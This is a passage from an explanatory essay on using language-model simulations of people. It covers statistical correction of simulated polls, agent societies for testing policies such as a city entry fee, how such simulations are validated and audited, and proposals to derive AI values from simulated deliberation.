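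2. Count how often the interval misses the human result. With few answers, the intervals are wide and seldom miss. With many, they close in on the model's own mistaken figure.
3. Choose the largest k for which misses stay rare. For a 95% interval, the limit is 2.5% of the questions, which leaves room for sampling error in the human results.

In the paper's illustration, the true figure is 40% and the model's is 60%. With about 18 or more simulated answers, the interval no longer contains the true figure.

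For yes-or-no questions, the chosen k also measures how many people the model is worth. Huang and colleagues compare the model to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. A model worth 40 people answers as if 40 people were hidden inside it, so asking it 10,000 times still draws on only those 40.

The resulting interval is right on average across questions similar to the earlier ones, so a bank of questions about presidential approval wouldn't help much with a question about an entry fee. Huang and colleagues found that the number of human respondents a model was worth varied considerably between models and between topics.

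### Subtracting the error

Statistical correction needs no such bank, because it measures the error on the question itself. Suppose the city simulates 10,000 residents, and 62% of them support the fee. It also interviews a random sample of 500 real residents and simulates each of those from the same kind of description. Of the 500 people, 53% support the fee, compared with 61% of their simulated counterparts. The model has overstated support by 8 points among the people for whom both answers exist, so the city takes 8 points off the total:

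corrected estimate = simulated mean + average of (human answer − simulated answer)

= 62 + (53 − 61) = 54%.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this into a general method for estimating averages, regression coefficients and other quantities. Its confidence intervals are valid however inaccurate the model is. If the model had overstated support by another 30 points everywhere, the corrected estimate would be 92 + (53 − 91), which is still 54%.

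The same sum in a different order shows where the information comes from:

53 + (62 − 61) = 54%.

The estimate starts with the 500 people's answers. The city then uses the model to correct for chance in who was sampled. The model predicts slightly less support for the fee among these 500 people than among residents in general, so the city adjusts the sample's result upwards by one point. The model can overstate support overall without affecting this adjustment, as long as it correctly predicts which people are more favourable than others.

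### How much the simulation adds

If the model is bad at that, the adjustment adds noise. In *PPI++* (2023), some of the same researchers therefore gave the adjustment a weight, λ:

corrected estimate = human mean + λ × (simulated mean for everyone − simulated mean for the sample).

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the model's answers. The researcher chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise, based on how strongly simulated and real answers correlate in the human sample. If the correlation, r, is 0.2 and both sets of answers have the same variance, the best weight is about 0.2, and the city's estimate becomes 53.2% instead of 54%.

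With the best weight and unlimited simulated answers, n people give as precise an estimate as

n / (1 − r²)

people would give by themselves. This is called the effective sample size. The r² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the model accounts for. The rest still has to average out through interviews, however many simulated answers the city buys.

| Correlation between simulated and real answers | What 500 people are worth with the best weight | With a weight of 1 |
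|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 521 | 313 |
| 0.3 | 549 | 357 |
| 0.5 | 667 | 500 |
| 0.7 | 980 | 833 |
| 0.9 | 2,632 | 2,500 |

The last column assumes that simulated and real answers have the same variance. Under that assumption, the original method is less precise than using the human sample alone when the correlation is below 0.5.

The Columbia digital twins had a correlation of 0.20, which corresponds to the first row. The city's margin of error would fall from 4.4 points to 4.3 at that correlation, and to 3.1 at a correlation of 0.7.

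### What the correction assumes

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions behind the method. The most important is that the people in the human sample come from the same population as the people the city simulates, and that chance alone determines who gets interviewed. Otherwise, the 8-point gap among the 500 may differ from the gap in the city. If residents who hang up on pollsters are more hostile to the fee than the model predicts, 8 points is too small a correction. An ordinary survey of the same 500 people would also be biased, so the method doesn't make things worse here, but it can't solve the problem of low response rates.

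Pollsters can reweight the sample to match the population, as they already do. Hullman and colleagues describe a more robust method, which gives the right answer if either the reweighting or the model of people's answers is correct.

The question and the model also have to stay the same. Suppose the developer updates the model after the city has simulated the 500, and the new version overstates support by only 3 points. If the new version puts total support at 57%, the correct figure is 54%. But if the city subtracts the old version's error of 8 points, it gets 49% and wrongly concludes that support falls short of a majority.

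Finally, the researcher mustn't train the model on the same people used to measure its error. Song and colleagues call this "double-dipping" and show that it makes confidence intervals too narrow, using house prices predicted from satellite images as an example. Choi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model has memorised the human sample's answers. It reproduces them perfectly, so the measured error is zero and the correction changes nothing. In their study, one fine-tuned model gave a set of false claims an average rating of 1.57 on a four-point scale, when the true human average was 2.04. The correction moved the estimate only to 1.58.

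A city with enough interviews can use some to train the model and others to correct its simulated answers. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tried different splits of 1,000 human answers and got the lowest error with 200 for training and 800 for correction.

Even when all the assumptions hold, correcting the overall estimate can make the estimate for a subgroup less accurate. Suppose the model overstates support by 2 points among bus passengers and by 14 among drivers, an average of 8. If the city subtracts 8 points from both, its figure for bus passengers goes from 2 points too high to 6 points too low. In a survey of what Americans eat, Krsteski and colleagues found that an overall correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups they report but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Correcting each group separately would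 avoid this, but it requires enough real people in each group.

### Gains on real data

Krsteski and colleagues tested the method on three questions: how many calories people eat in a day, whether they live better than their parents did, and how well Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of their decisions. They used four small or inexpensive models, several ways of simulating people, and 100 human answers per question. The average error of the simulation methods ranged from 35% to 86% of the true value without correction, and from about 3% to 5% with the best weight.

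Most of the improvement came from replacing the simulated answers with human ones. The best weights on the simulated answers averaged 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 for the three questions, so the corrected estimates were close to what the 100 people had said. The simulations increased the effective sample size by between 1% and 7% on average, and by 14% in the best case, which is like interviewing 14 more people. With a weight of 1, the effective sample size fell from 100 to between 57 and 68.

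Choi and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They used 74 people from a South Korean survey about Covid to correct four simulations that relied on prompts alone. Before correction, the simulations' average ratings of true claims ranged from 2.98 to 3.45. Afterwards, they all fell between 3.07 and 3.09, because the same 74 people largely determined them. The real average was 3.13. One simulation had matched it exactly, so the correction made that simulation slightly less accurate. The method is unbiased over many samples, but a single small sample can differ from the population by chance.

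The largest test is in *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025). They propose treating human responses as the gold standard and a model's predictions as extra observations that may or may not be informative. Researchers first calculate how many of each to buy. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. According to Hullman and colleagues, this raised the effective sample size to 11,275 at most, a gain of about 13%. For a simple average, the formula would give that gain at a correlation of about 0.35.

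Better models should raise these figures, and most of the models in these tests are now old, but people's inconsistency sets a limit. Jessica Hullman makes this point in *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), where she contrasts behaviour with the labelling of texts, where human judges agree more and models help more. In the economic games that Park and colleagues used, people's choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.44. If each choice consists of a stable tendency plus random variation, a perfect model of the tendency would have an r² of 0.44. That model would make a sample of 500 people as precise as one of about 893, and no model could do better.

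Pollsters already get some of this gain by weighting a sample by age, education and past vote. Like the simulation, weighting corrects for chance differences between the sample and the population. A language model given only those facts about each resident can add little to ordinary weighting, unless it captures a pattern in them that the pollster has missed.

### When it is worth the money

Experiments are a more promising use, because the city can get the same simulated resident's answer both with and without telling them that the fee will pay for buses. A real resident can be in only one of those groups. Taking the difference between the two simulated answers largely cancels out anything that makes that resident generally friendly or hostile to the fee. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) derives estimators that use such pairs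 and remain unbiased, because they still rely on random assignment of real people.

*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), a software guide, includes an example with a $5,000 budget, in which each human respondent costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. Spending the whole budget on people buys 1,000 respondents. The recommended alternative is 970 people and 7,500 simulated respondents, with two predictions for each simulated respondent, which gives about the same precision as surveying 1,900 people.

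The data in this example are invented, though, and they favor the model. The guide creates each prediction by adding noise to the person's actual answer, which produces correlations of roughly 0.64 to 0.77. In a simple poll of 1,000 people with a correlation of 0.2, giving up 30 interviews to buy 15,000 predictions would yield the precision of about 1,008 interviews, and most pollsters would not complicate their analysis for so small a gain.

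High correlations depend on knowing a lot about each person, and the method needs the same information about everyone it simulates, not only those who answer the new question. A city that has only census descriptions of its residents can't use a model that needs a two-hour interview. A polling firm that has already interviewed 10,000 panel members could put each new question to 500 of them, simulate the other 9,500, and measure the correlation every time. At a correlation of 0.5, the combined estimate would be about as precise as one from 656 real answers. If the correlation were near zero on some unfamiliar question, the simulated answers would get little weight, and the firm would still have its 500 real answers.

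## Testing policies on societies of interacting agents

Statistical correction works when researchers can ask some real people the same question. A council that wants to know how an entry fee would affect its city over two years can't interview anyone who has lived through it, and the outcome would depend partly on how residents influenced each other. Some researchers therefore use agent societies, where they can change a policy and see what happens as the agents talk, trade or post messages.

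### How an agent society works

The approach became popular in 2023 with Generative Agents, a simulated town of 25 inhabitants. According to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025), the agents perceive their surroundings, store and retrieve memories, reflect on them and make plans. Later systems include AgentSociety, with more than 10,000 agents, and OASIS, which can simulate social media with up to a million.

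*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates 25 agents that need resources to stay alive and earn them by working in one of three factories. Each round represents a day.

1. The program gives each agent a description of what it can observe, such as its savings and workplace, and its own notes on recent days.
2. The agent writes a short reflection on its situation, which serves as a plan.
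3. Agents send each other messages.
4. Each agent picks an action from a fixed list, such as keeping its job, looking for another, giving resources away or attacking someone.
5. Ordinary code works out the consequences. A factory's output rises with the number of workers and then levels off, the workers share it equally, and an agent that can't cover its daily needs drops out.
6. Each agent summarises the day for its memory, and the next round begins.

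Zhang and colleagues study communities of AI agents, so their agents don't play people. To simulate a city, a researcher would add a persona to each agent's prompt. An agent playing a shopkeeper might read that sales are down, recall an electrician's complaint about a fee and post an angry message, which other agents would read in the next round. The researcher doesn't have to write a rule for when shopkeepers protest, but without one it is hard to find out why a protest started.

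### What the policy tests compared

*Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents* (Xia, Horian and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of 1,068 Dutch tenants about energy-saving renovations. The researchers gave a model two short descriptions of each tenant, one of the benefits the tenant would value and one of the obstacles, such as fear of a higher rent. The model then answered questions on a five-point scale, such as how much the tenant cared about having a warmer home, and the researchers compared its answers with the tenant's own.

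The descriptions and a prompt to reason about costs and benefits reduced GPT-3.5's average error from 1.48 points to 1.03. A smaller model that the researchers trained on some of the answers reduced it to 0.87. However, 36% of the real answers were "neutral", so a program that always answered "neutral" would have an average error of about 0.91 and would be exactly right almost as often as the best model, which was exactly right 37% of the time. The models in this study are old or small, so better ones might predict answers more accurately from the same descriptions.

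The study tests whether a description of someone's worries helps to predict their survey answers, which is useful to know before building a society of agents. But even perfect answers wouldn't show how tenants respond to a policy, because the simulated tenants never interacted and the researchers didn't vary the rent, the subsidy or the length of the building work.

Epidemics are a more natural subject for these simulations, because infection and behaviour affect each other. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes a simulation by Williams and colleagues in which agents decided whether to stay at home or quarantine during an outbreak. Such simulations could provide information that epidemic modellers have lacked. CovidSim's modellers, for example, didn't know how quickly people would isolate or how well social distancing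 would work.

But Williams and colleagues compared their agents' behaviour only with the general pattern of the Covid-19 pandemic. Staying at home when a disease spreads is plausible behaviour, but a health ministry needs to know whether 30% or 70% of people would do it, and how that share would change after a month. The language model's training data also covered the pandemic, so its agents may have been repeating what people did in 2020. A simulated campaign against vaccine hesitancy would also need to be checked against numbers from a real campaign, preferably one run after the model's training ended.

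*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists universal basic income, polarisation, inflammatory messages and hurricanes among the subjects that researchers have studied with AgentSociety, and argues that such experiments would be unethical, impractical or impossible with people. This is only partly true of basic income, since a government can pay a random group of people for a few years and compare them with a control group. Researchers could simulate the same trial and check whether the agents changed their working hours and spending as the recipients did.

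That check would miss the effects that an agent society is meant to capture. Suppose a trial pays 1,000 people in a large city $500 a month, and each spends $100 of it on better housing. Rents will hardly move. If all 500,000 adults receive the money and try to do the same, they will compete for about the same number of flats, and rents may rise a lot. A simulation could match the trial perfectly and still mispredict rents when everyone receives the money.

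*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used interacting agents to simulate a market in which AI companies compete for high test scores. Language models made the decisions of the companies, funders and a regulator, while 51 groups of consumers followed written rules. The study compared a market where the test questions are public with one where they are private. Over 40 monthly rounds, keeping the questions private narrowed the gap between a product's scores and its users' satisfaction on most tests, but widened it on a few.

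Because this comparison was between two versions of the simulation, it can show that private tests might backfire under certain conditions, but not that they do in the real market. Dave and colleagues make only the weaker claim, calling the simulation a "hypothesis generator", and they acknowledge that their assumptions partly define the gap they measured. They also ran a version in which every decision followed written rules. This version needed few enough resources to run many times, so they relied on it for statistical patterns and used the language-model version mainly to study the agents' reasons. Anyone simulating the entry fee could use the two kinds of simulation in the same way.

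### How researchers have checked agent societies

Weak comparisons are common in studies of agent societies. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 such studies, found through a search in March 2025, and recorded the main way each checked its results, counting some studies more than once.

| Main check | Studies |
|---|---|
| Judgement by people or by a language model | 12 |
| Resemblance to known social patterns | 14 |
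| Comparison with data from people | 12 |
| Comparison with another model | 2 |
| Internal consistency | 1 |

Fifteen of the studies relied entirely on subjective checks. Some used a language model to judge whether the simulated behaviour was believable, although language models tend to favour their own output. Comparing the simulation with known social patterns is also a weak check, because the model was probably trained on the research that describes them. If agents form echo chambers, for example, this may result from their interaction, or the model may be reproducing what sociologists have written about echo chambers.

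Data from people help to check a simulation only if they concern the behaviour relevant to the question being studied. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of simulations meant to show how a feed algorithm affects social media users. Researchers often check whether the simulated posts read like real ones, but the algorithm's effect depends more on who sees a post and who shares it.

Most of the studies also reported a single run. Because language models generate text partly at random, a second run might have ended differently. If a simulated city riots over the entry fee, the council needs to know whether it rioted in 90 of 100 runs or in the only run.

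Cost is part of the reason. In an example from Larooij and Törnberg, 100 agents each interact ten times per step for 100 steps, which requires 100,000 calls to a model. At OpenAI's prices in June 2025, one run cost $5 with the cheapest model and $100 with a more capable one. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs. That comes to $5,000 with the cheapest model and $100,000 with the more capable one, though Larooij and Törnberg incorrectly give the latter figure as half a million dollars.

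### Whether language models make validation harder

Social scientists doubted that older agent-based models, whose agents followed a few if-then rules, could represent people who remember, argue and tell stories. Language-model agents can do all three, at least in text, and can respond to a policy the modeller never anticipated. In the first version of their review, Larooij and Törnberg add a deeper reason for interest in these agents. People, unlike starlings in a flock, notice the social patterns they are part of, name them and react to the names. Once a newspaper calls the entry fee a "war on motorists", drivers may start to see themselves as a group under attack. A rule-based model can include this reaction only if the modeller anticipates it.

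Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may make validation harder. It is almost impossible to tell why a model produced a particular answer. Models also misrepresent social groups, and their behaviour can become erratic in situations unlike those in their training data, such as those an untried policy creates. In Schelling's model of segregation, anyone can change the share of similar neighbours that a household requires and see the effect, but a language-model agent has no such number to adjust.

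As a result, they say, these simulations are neither as clear as a simple thought experiment nor as reliable as a model fitted to data. This criticism is convincing when the goal is to explain a result. If a society of language-model agents became segregated, a researcher would have trouble showing which of the agents' many tendencies caused it.

Larooij and Törnberg are less convincing about comparison with real people. A researcher can give a language-model agent and a person the same survey or experiment and measure the difference, whereas the if-then rules of older models often had no human counterpart to test. They note that about half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which they see as progress over the older field. Language-model agents may therefore be easier to test individually than those in older models, even though the society they form is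 harder to understand.

### Agents that follow the crowd

Testing agents one at a time can miss errors that appear only when they interact. OASIS reports a herd effect among its agents, in which an early like or dislike on a comment influences how later readers react to it. The effect was stronger among the agents than among people. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the agents were less critical of what they read.

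Small errors of this kind can grow quickly. Suppose each complaint about the entry fee prompts c further complaints on average. An initial 100 complaints then grow to

100 / (1 − c),

which has the same form as the formula for climate feedbacks. If c is 0.5, the total is 200. If the agents copy each other a little too readily and c is 0.8, the total is 500. At 1 or above, complaints keep spreading until they run out of people. A survey of the agents before the fee began wouldn't reveal the problem, because each agent would answer alone.

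### Agents that never had the right values

A simulated debate also depends on the agents holding the views the researcher gave them. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, based some 1,200 personas on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. They described each person's values on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. Pairs of agents then discussed subjects such as the retirement age and water limits for farmers, and each agent took part in about six conversations.

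Another language model judged whether the agents expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations and whether those values changed later. The results below use the stricter of two standards.

| Model | Expressed assigned values at the start | Changed later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32% | 6.4% |

Most agents therefore had the wrong values from the beginning and kept them. The low rates of change resemble the stability of people's basic values, but they don't make the agents accurate if the starting values are wrong. The measure understates change because it compares the first two conversations with the full history, which includes them. Because judging values from a conversation is subjective, Atif and colleagues treat all the percentages as approximate.

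The errors didn't cancel out across the population. People with middling positions on both scales made up 20% of the original sample but only 7% to 13% of the agents. The share with traditional, survival-focused values rose from 10% to between 18% and 39%, depending on the model. A council using such a simulation might conclude that its residents had little room for compromise only because the simulation had too few moderates.

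Agents told to argue persuasively did worst. Their odds of failing to express their assigned values were roughly three to five times those of agents with the comparison style. This would be a serious fault in a simulated campaign about the fee, because the agents doing most of the persuading would be especially likely to argue from the wrong values.

Without demographic details in the prompt, GPT-4o's success rate rose to 71% and Gemini's to 68%. This suggests the models had been relying on stereotypes, of elderly farmers for example, instead of the values in the prompt. But this test used only 82 personas, chosen to cover the combinations of values evenly, so some of the improvement may come from the different mix of personas. Leaving out demographics would also be a problem for a council that wants to know how the fee affects pensioners.

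Zhang and colleagues show how much the mix of values can matter. In their simulated community, 25 AI agents competed for factory jobs. When they removed benevolence, or concern for others, from all of the agents, the community quickly collapsed. The outcome changed abruptly when about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence. A real city won't have the same tipping point, but if a simulated society has any tipping point, getting the values of a quarter of its members wrong could reverse the result of a policy test.

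### Robustness audits

A researcher can look for some of these faults without human data by checking whether the result holds under changes that shouldn't affect it. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents choose ten times whether to cooperate. Each time, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5.

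Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants as many points as possible. The researchers wrote it as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. In games between two GPT-5.2 agents, agents given the bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents given the paragraph. The gap was about 77 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2, so a test on DeepSeek alone would have missed this effect.

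Ye and colleagues call this a "butterfly effect", in which small differences between agents grow as they interact. Their results for agents playing alone against a fixed program partly support that. Against a program that always cooperated, agents with the list earned 0.54 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. Cheating this program gains exactly 2 points, so the difference in cooperation was about 27 percentage points, far less than the 76-point difference when two agents played each other. But agents with the table earned 2 points more per round than agents with the paragraph, so they must have cheated every time while the others always cooperated. Because the program never reacted, the format alone must have reversed the agents' behaviour, without any amplification through interaction.

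Other choices mattered much less. How the researchers presented the game's history had little effect. In a second simulation, where 100 agents discussed AI regulation on a social network, changing how much the agents remembered made no significant difference. Doubling the number of posts in their feeds raised the share of interactions between agents on the same side from 54% to 57%.

Some sensitivity is also informative. When the researchers started with a network in which like-minded agents were slightly more connected, the share of interactions within the same side rose from 46% to 54%. Real social networks also vary in how connected like-minded people are, so this result helps show where the finding applies. A finding that depends on bulleted lists, however, is a product of the software, because bulleted lists have no counterpart in society.

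Ye and colleagues propose that the amount of checking should depend on the claim being made. Someone using a simulation to suggest ideas needs only to show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, run or model. Someone evaluating a policy needs the most thorough audit, covering the agents, their interactions and the environment. They answer critics who say that every scientific method is sensitive to its set-up by arguing that other fields have developed standard ways of dealing with that sensitivity.

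They accept that nobody can test every choice, and suggest starting with those most likely to affect the claim. Testing can also be affordable. Atif and colleagues spent about $450 on their entire GPT-4o simulation, so 30 similar runs would cost about $13,500, which is little for a city about to install cameras on every road into its centre.

A simulation can pass an audit and still be inaccurate. For example, agents might follow the crowd too readily under every prompt and in every model, so changing the prompt or the model wouldn't reveal the error.

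### Measuring what a model can match

When a simulation fails to match real data, its builders can usually blame the settings. Zhao and colleagues, who filmed the crowd leaving a football stadium, propose a way to tell whether the model itself is at fault. They define a model's "capacity frontier" as the lowest combinations of errors it can reach under any plausible settings. If the model still gets the crowd's direction wrong at this frontier, it probably lacks something, such as a reason for people to walk towards their families instead of the exits.

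Comparing frontiers is also a fair way to judge whether richer agents are worth having. If a researcher compares one version of a rule-based model with one version of a language-model simulation, the second may do better only because its settings were better chosen. Comparing frontiers shows whether the simulation can match anything that the rule-based model couldn't under any of the settings tried. Both need similar numbers of settings and runs, because trying more settings can only improve a model's best results, and with few runs per setting some of those results will be luck.

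In the stadium, adding language-model decisions made the crowd's direction more accurate, but made people's positions and the number of people in the area over time less accurate. A revised version improved the number over time and recovered the accuracy of the positions, while keeping much of the gain in direction. This is some of the better evidence that richer agents can make a simulation more realistic, though it also shows that they don't always do so. Without the video, the researchers would not have known that their first version had become less accurate on two of the three measures.

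A wider frontier is not proof of better predictions, however, because a more flexible model can also overfit.

### What would make a policy test believable

Larooij and Törnberg set three minimum requirements for checking a simulation. The check has to concern the behaviour the simulation is meant to inform us about, it has to use evidence from people, and the result has to hold over several runs. When the simulation is used to test a policy, researchers should also make a prediction before the outcome is known.

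Before another city introduces an entry fee, researchers could simulate it and publish their predictions for traffic, shop takings and public support after one month, six months and a year. They would report how much the results varied across many runs, several language models and different wordings of the same personas. Simulated experiments often produce effects where people show none, so the researchers would also simulate a change that should have no effect, such as a new design for parking signs. If the agents protested about the signs, their reaction to the fee would be a poor guide to the public's.

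The timing of the predictions matters because a simulation could get the first month right by predicting only individual opinions. If it also gets the next year right, including any change in support as drivers find new routes and neighbours compare bills, that is evidence that it captures how people interact and how they adapt to a policy (the problem behind the Lucas critique).

The simulation should also predict the fee's effect more accurately than simpler methods. One is to assume that the fee will have the average effect of earlier fees elsewhere. Another is to ask a language model to forecast the effect directly, without simulating anyone, which worked well for economic trials. A simulation that is no more accurate may still suggest risks to look into, but the council would have no reason to trust its numbers.

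A simulation could match the results in one city by luck, so researchers would need to compare its predictions with results in perhaps ten or twenty cities. They can do this only for policies that many places adopt in a similar form. Road charges might eventually qualify, but a national basic income probably wouldn't, because few countries are likely to introduce one and each would do it differently.

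## Simulated deliberation as a source of values for AI systems

No later measurement will settle what an AI system ought to do, whereas researchers can eventually compare a simulated road charge with a real one. If a driver asks a chatbot whether the city's entry fee is fair, the chatbot could take a side, set out both cases or decline to answer. Reasonable people who know the same facts will disagree about which is best. At present, the company that built the chatbot usually decides.

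A mini-public, a small group of randomly selected citizens who study a question, discuss it and reach a decision, could choose an AI system's values. But in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, estimated that a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. It can also take months. A mini-public could write general rules for a chatbot, but it couldn't judge every example that a developer uses to teach a model those rules, because there may be millions.

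### Leike's proposal

Leike proposes a four-step process in which language models imitate mini-publics. It covers only choices that a society has to make together, such as what people may use AI for and how it behaves by default. It doesn't address how an assistant should adapt to its own user.

1. Collect questions on which values differ, starting with hard cases from real chatbot conversations.
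2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them, and record everything. Each person first writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views. AI assistants look up facts and suggest compromises, so that people can concentrate on the value judgements.
3. Train a language model on the recordings, so that it learns to argue and decide as a person with a given background would.
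4. Put a new question to many copies of the model, each with a different background. Let them deliberate, then combine their conclusions into one answer.

Choosing how to count the votes in the last step is itself a value choice. A simple vote tends to override small groups that care a great deal. Leike also considers quadratic voting, in which casting n votes on a question costs n² credits. Someone with 100 credits could cast one vote on each of 100 questions or ten votes on a single one. Real voters might secretly trade votes, but a developer can prevent simulated voters from doing so. However, quadratic voting would require the simulation to be right about how strongly people feel as well as which side they take.

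Leike suggests several ways to tell whether the training has worked. A developer can measure how well the model predicts the recorded words, but this mostly rewards guessing people's phrasing. Participants can rate how well the model represents them. Leike most values testing whether a simulated mini-public reaches the same decision as a real one, and he wants developers to keep testing this after the system is in use. This requires simulated participants with the backgrounds of real people who are available to deliberate.

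Checking a simulation against 30 real mini-publics, at $300,000 each, would cost $9 million, which a leading AI company could afford. If the simulation matched 27 of the 30 decisions, the true rate of agreement would probably lie between 74% and 97%, provided the developer had picked the questions at random. Even at 90% agreement, a simulation that answered a million questions would differ from real mini-publics on about 100,000 of them.

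Leike acknowledges weaknesses in his proposal. Models stereotype people, and in 2023 they were poor at simulating how someone changes their mind. Nobody is clearly to blame for a bad decision, and most people never take part. He wants humans involved in every important decision and proposes simulation as a cheap approximation for the rest.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Leike presents this as a practical step towards a much more ambitious idea. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, proposed that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It is "extrapolated" because the AI must infer it from what people are like now, and "coherent" because the AI should act only where those improved wishes agree.

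Leike's simulated citizens are less idealised. They are well informed and discuss the issues properly, but are otherwise meant to hold the values of people alive today. A developer would have to make them wiser to get closer to Yudkowsky's idea, but Leike points out that education and critical thinking tend to change people's values, so a much wiser simulated electrician might no longer represent the real one. Leike would therefore wait for real people to change their views and then record new deliberations, although this limits moral progress to the speed at which people change.

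The more idealised version is also much harder to test. A developer can check a simulation of a weekend's discussion by holding the discussion with real people, but nobody can check a prediction of what those people would conclude after a century of learning. Accuracy in the first case is weak evidence of accuracy in the second. The test for coherence is also easy to pass by mistake, because simulated people tend to be too alike, and their wishes may agree where those of real people would conflict.

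### Letting a model invent the public

Skipping the recordings and relying on what a model has already learned about people is far cheaper. *Democratic AI Constitution Round Robin Debate and Synthesis*, an online post responding to OpenAI's call for ideas on steering AI democratically, uses GPT for nearly every step. The model listed dozens of social and political groups, selected five as the most common (millennials, women, conservatives, liberals and environmentalists) and wrote a set of rules for a chatbot from each group's point of view. It then simulated debates between pairs of groups and merged their rules.

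The debates were polite. Millennials wanted innovation, women wanted gender equality, and the merged rules included both. By the post's own account, the model did little more than combine the lists. The groups were placeholders for individual voters, who would write their own rules in the full version. The order of the merges would matter in that version too. The example stops after merging four groups, with the environmentalists left over. If they joined last and every merge were an even compromise, they would have half the influence on the final rules and the other four groups would have an eighth each. A commenter objected that the method relied too heavily on what a model learns about different viewpoints from web text, and wanted more input from users.

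Simulated people can also supply training data. Developers commonly train assistants on pairs of answers, where a human rater has marked which one they prefer. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) replaced the raters with 1,586 personas. To build them, the researchers took basic facts from American census records, added personality scores, and had GPT-4 fill in details such as lifestyle. For each pair, GPT-4 answered a question without seeing the persona, then rewrote the answer to suit the persona's values. The researchers recorded the rewritten answer as the persona's preferred one. With 200 pairs per persona, this produced 317,200 preferences.

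When GPT-4 played the personas and chose between the answers, it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time. Since GPT-4 had also written both answers, this mainly shows that it was consistent. In a separate check, 80 people each imitated one of 20 personas, and GPT-4's choices mostly agreed with theirs at a Cohen's kappa of 0.6 to 0.8. Kappa adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

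If chance would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.7 means GPT-4 and the participants agreed 85% of the time. But the participants were role-playing too. The result shows that they and GPT-4 had similar ideas about what someone of that description would prefer, and they could have shared a stereotype. Castricato and colleagues built the dataset to test methods of adapting AI to different users. It is useful for that because every method is tested against the same varied raters, but it isn't evidence of what Americans want.

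Training data based on real people's answers can work better than data based on invented personas. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) took the answers that 2,000 people in 20 countries gave to a large values survey and turned them into about 500,000 preferences. They trained models on the data for particular countries and compared how the models handled everyday dilemmas with each country's scores in a separate study of managers. For India, training on invented personas reduced the error by 7.0%, while training on the same amount of data based on real survey answers reduced it by 18.1%.

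The models trained for five countries, including Brazil and Zimbabwe, still kept only about 18% of the real variation between those countries. A different training method kept 30%, which suggests that the first method lost some of the information about each country in the data.

### Clones and representatives

Leike's third step requires a model that can take a particular person's part in a deliberation. The closest test is in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), by Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They distinguish a digital representative from a clone, which in every situation would be as likely as the person to say any given thing.

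Comparing a model with a clone can be too strict, because a person's spelling or tone may have no effect on the decision. It can also be too lenient, because small errors in what the model says may build up over several rounds of discussion. Jarrett and colleagues therefore judge a representative by the outcome:

gap = difference between (expected value of the outcome with the real people) and (expected value with their representatives).

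They take the largest gap across all the decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes that matter for the intended use. If the council only counts votes on the entry fee, a representative that votes as the electrician would is good enough, whatever reasons it gives. But if the council also collects objections and redesigns the fee to meet them, the representative also needs to give the reasons the electrician would.

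The experiment used data from 2,290 people in Britain who had taken part in 1,662 online discussions, in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model acting as mediator drafted a statement that the group might agree on, each person criticised the draft, and the model revised it. The participants never saw one another's contributions.

Jarrett and colleagues replaced only the criticisms. To write each criticism, a representative received the question, the opinion the person had just written, and the draft, so it already had the person's view in their own words. The researchers trained models of two sizes on part of the data and tested them on people and questions from the rest.

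In one exchange about a wealth tax, the real participant supported some tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model made nearly the same point. The smaller one agreed with the draft and praised its nuance, but left out the participant's worry.

When trained models served as representatives, the revised statements scored about as well as those based on the real criticisms, even when the models replaced everyone in the group. Untrained models did significantly worse. Replacing one person was an easy test because the mediator tended to ignore unusual criticisms. On how closely the revised statements matched the originals, the worst representatives scored 13% below the maximum when they replaced one person and 30% below it when they replaced the whole group.

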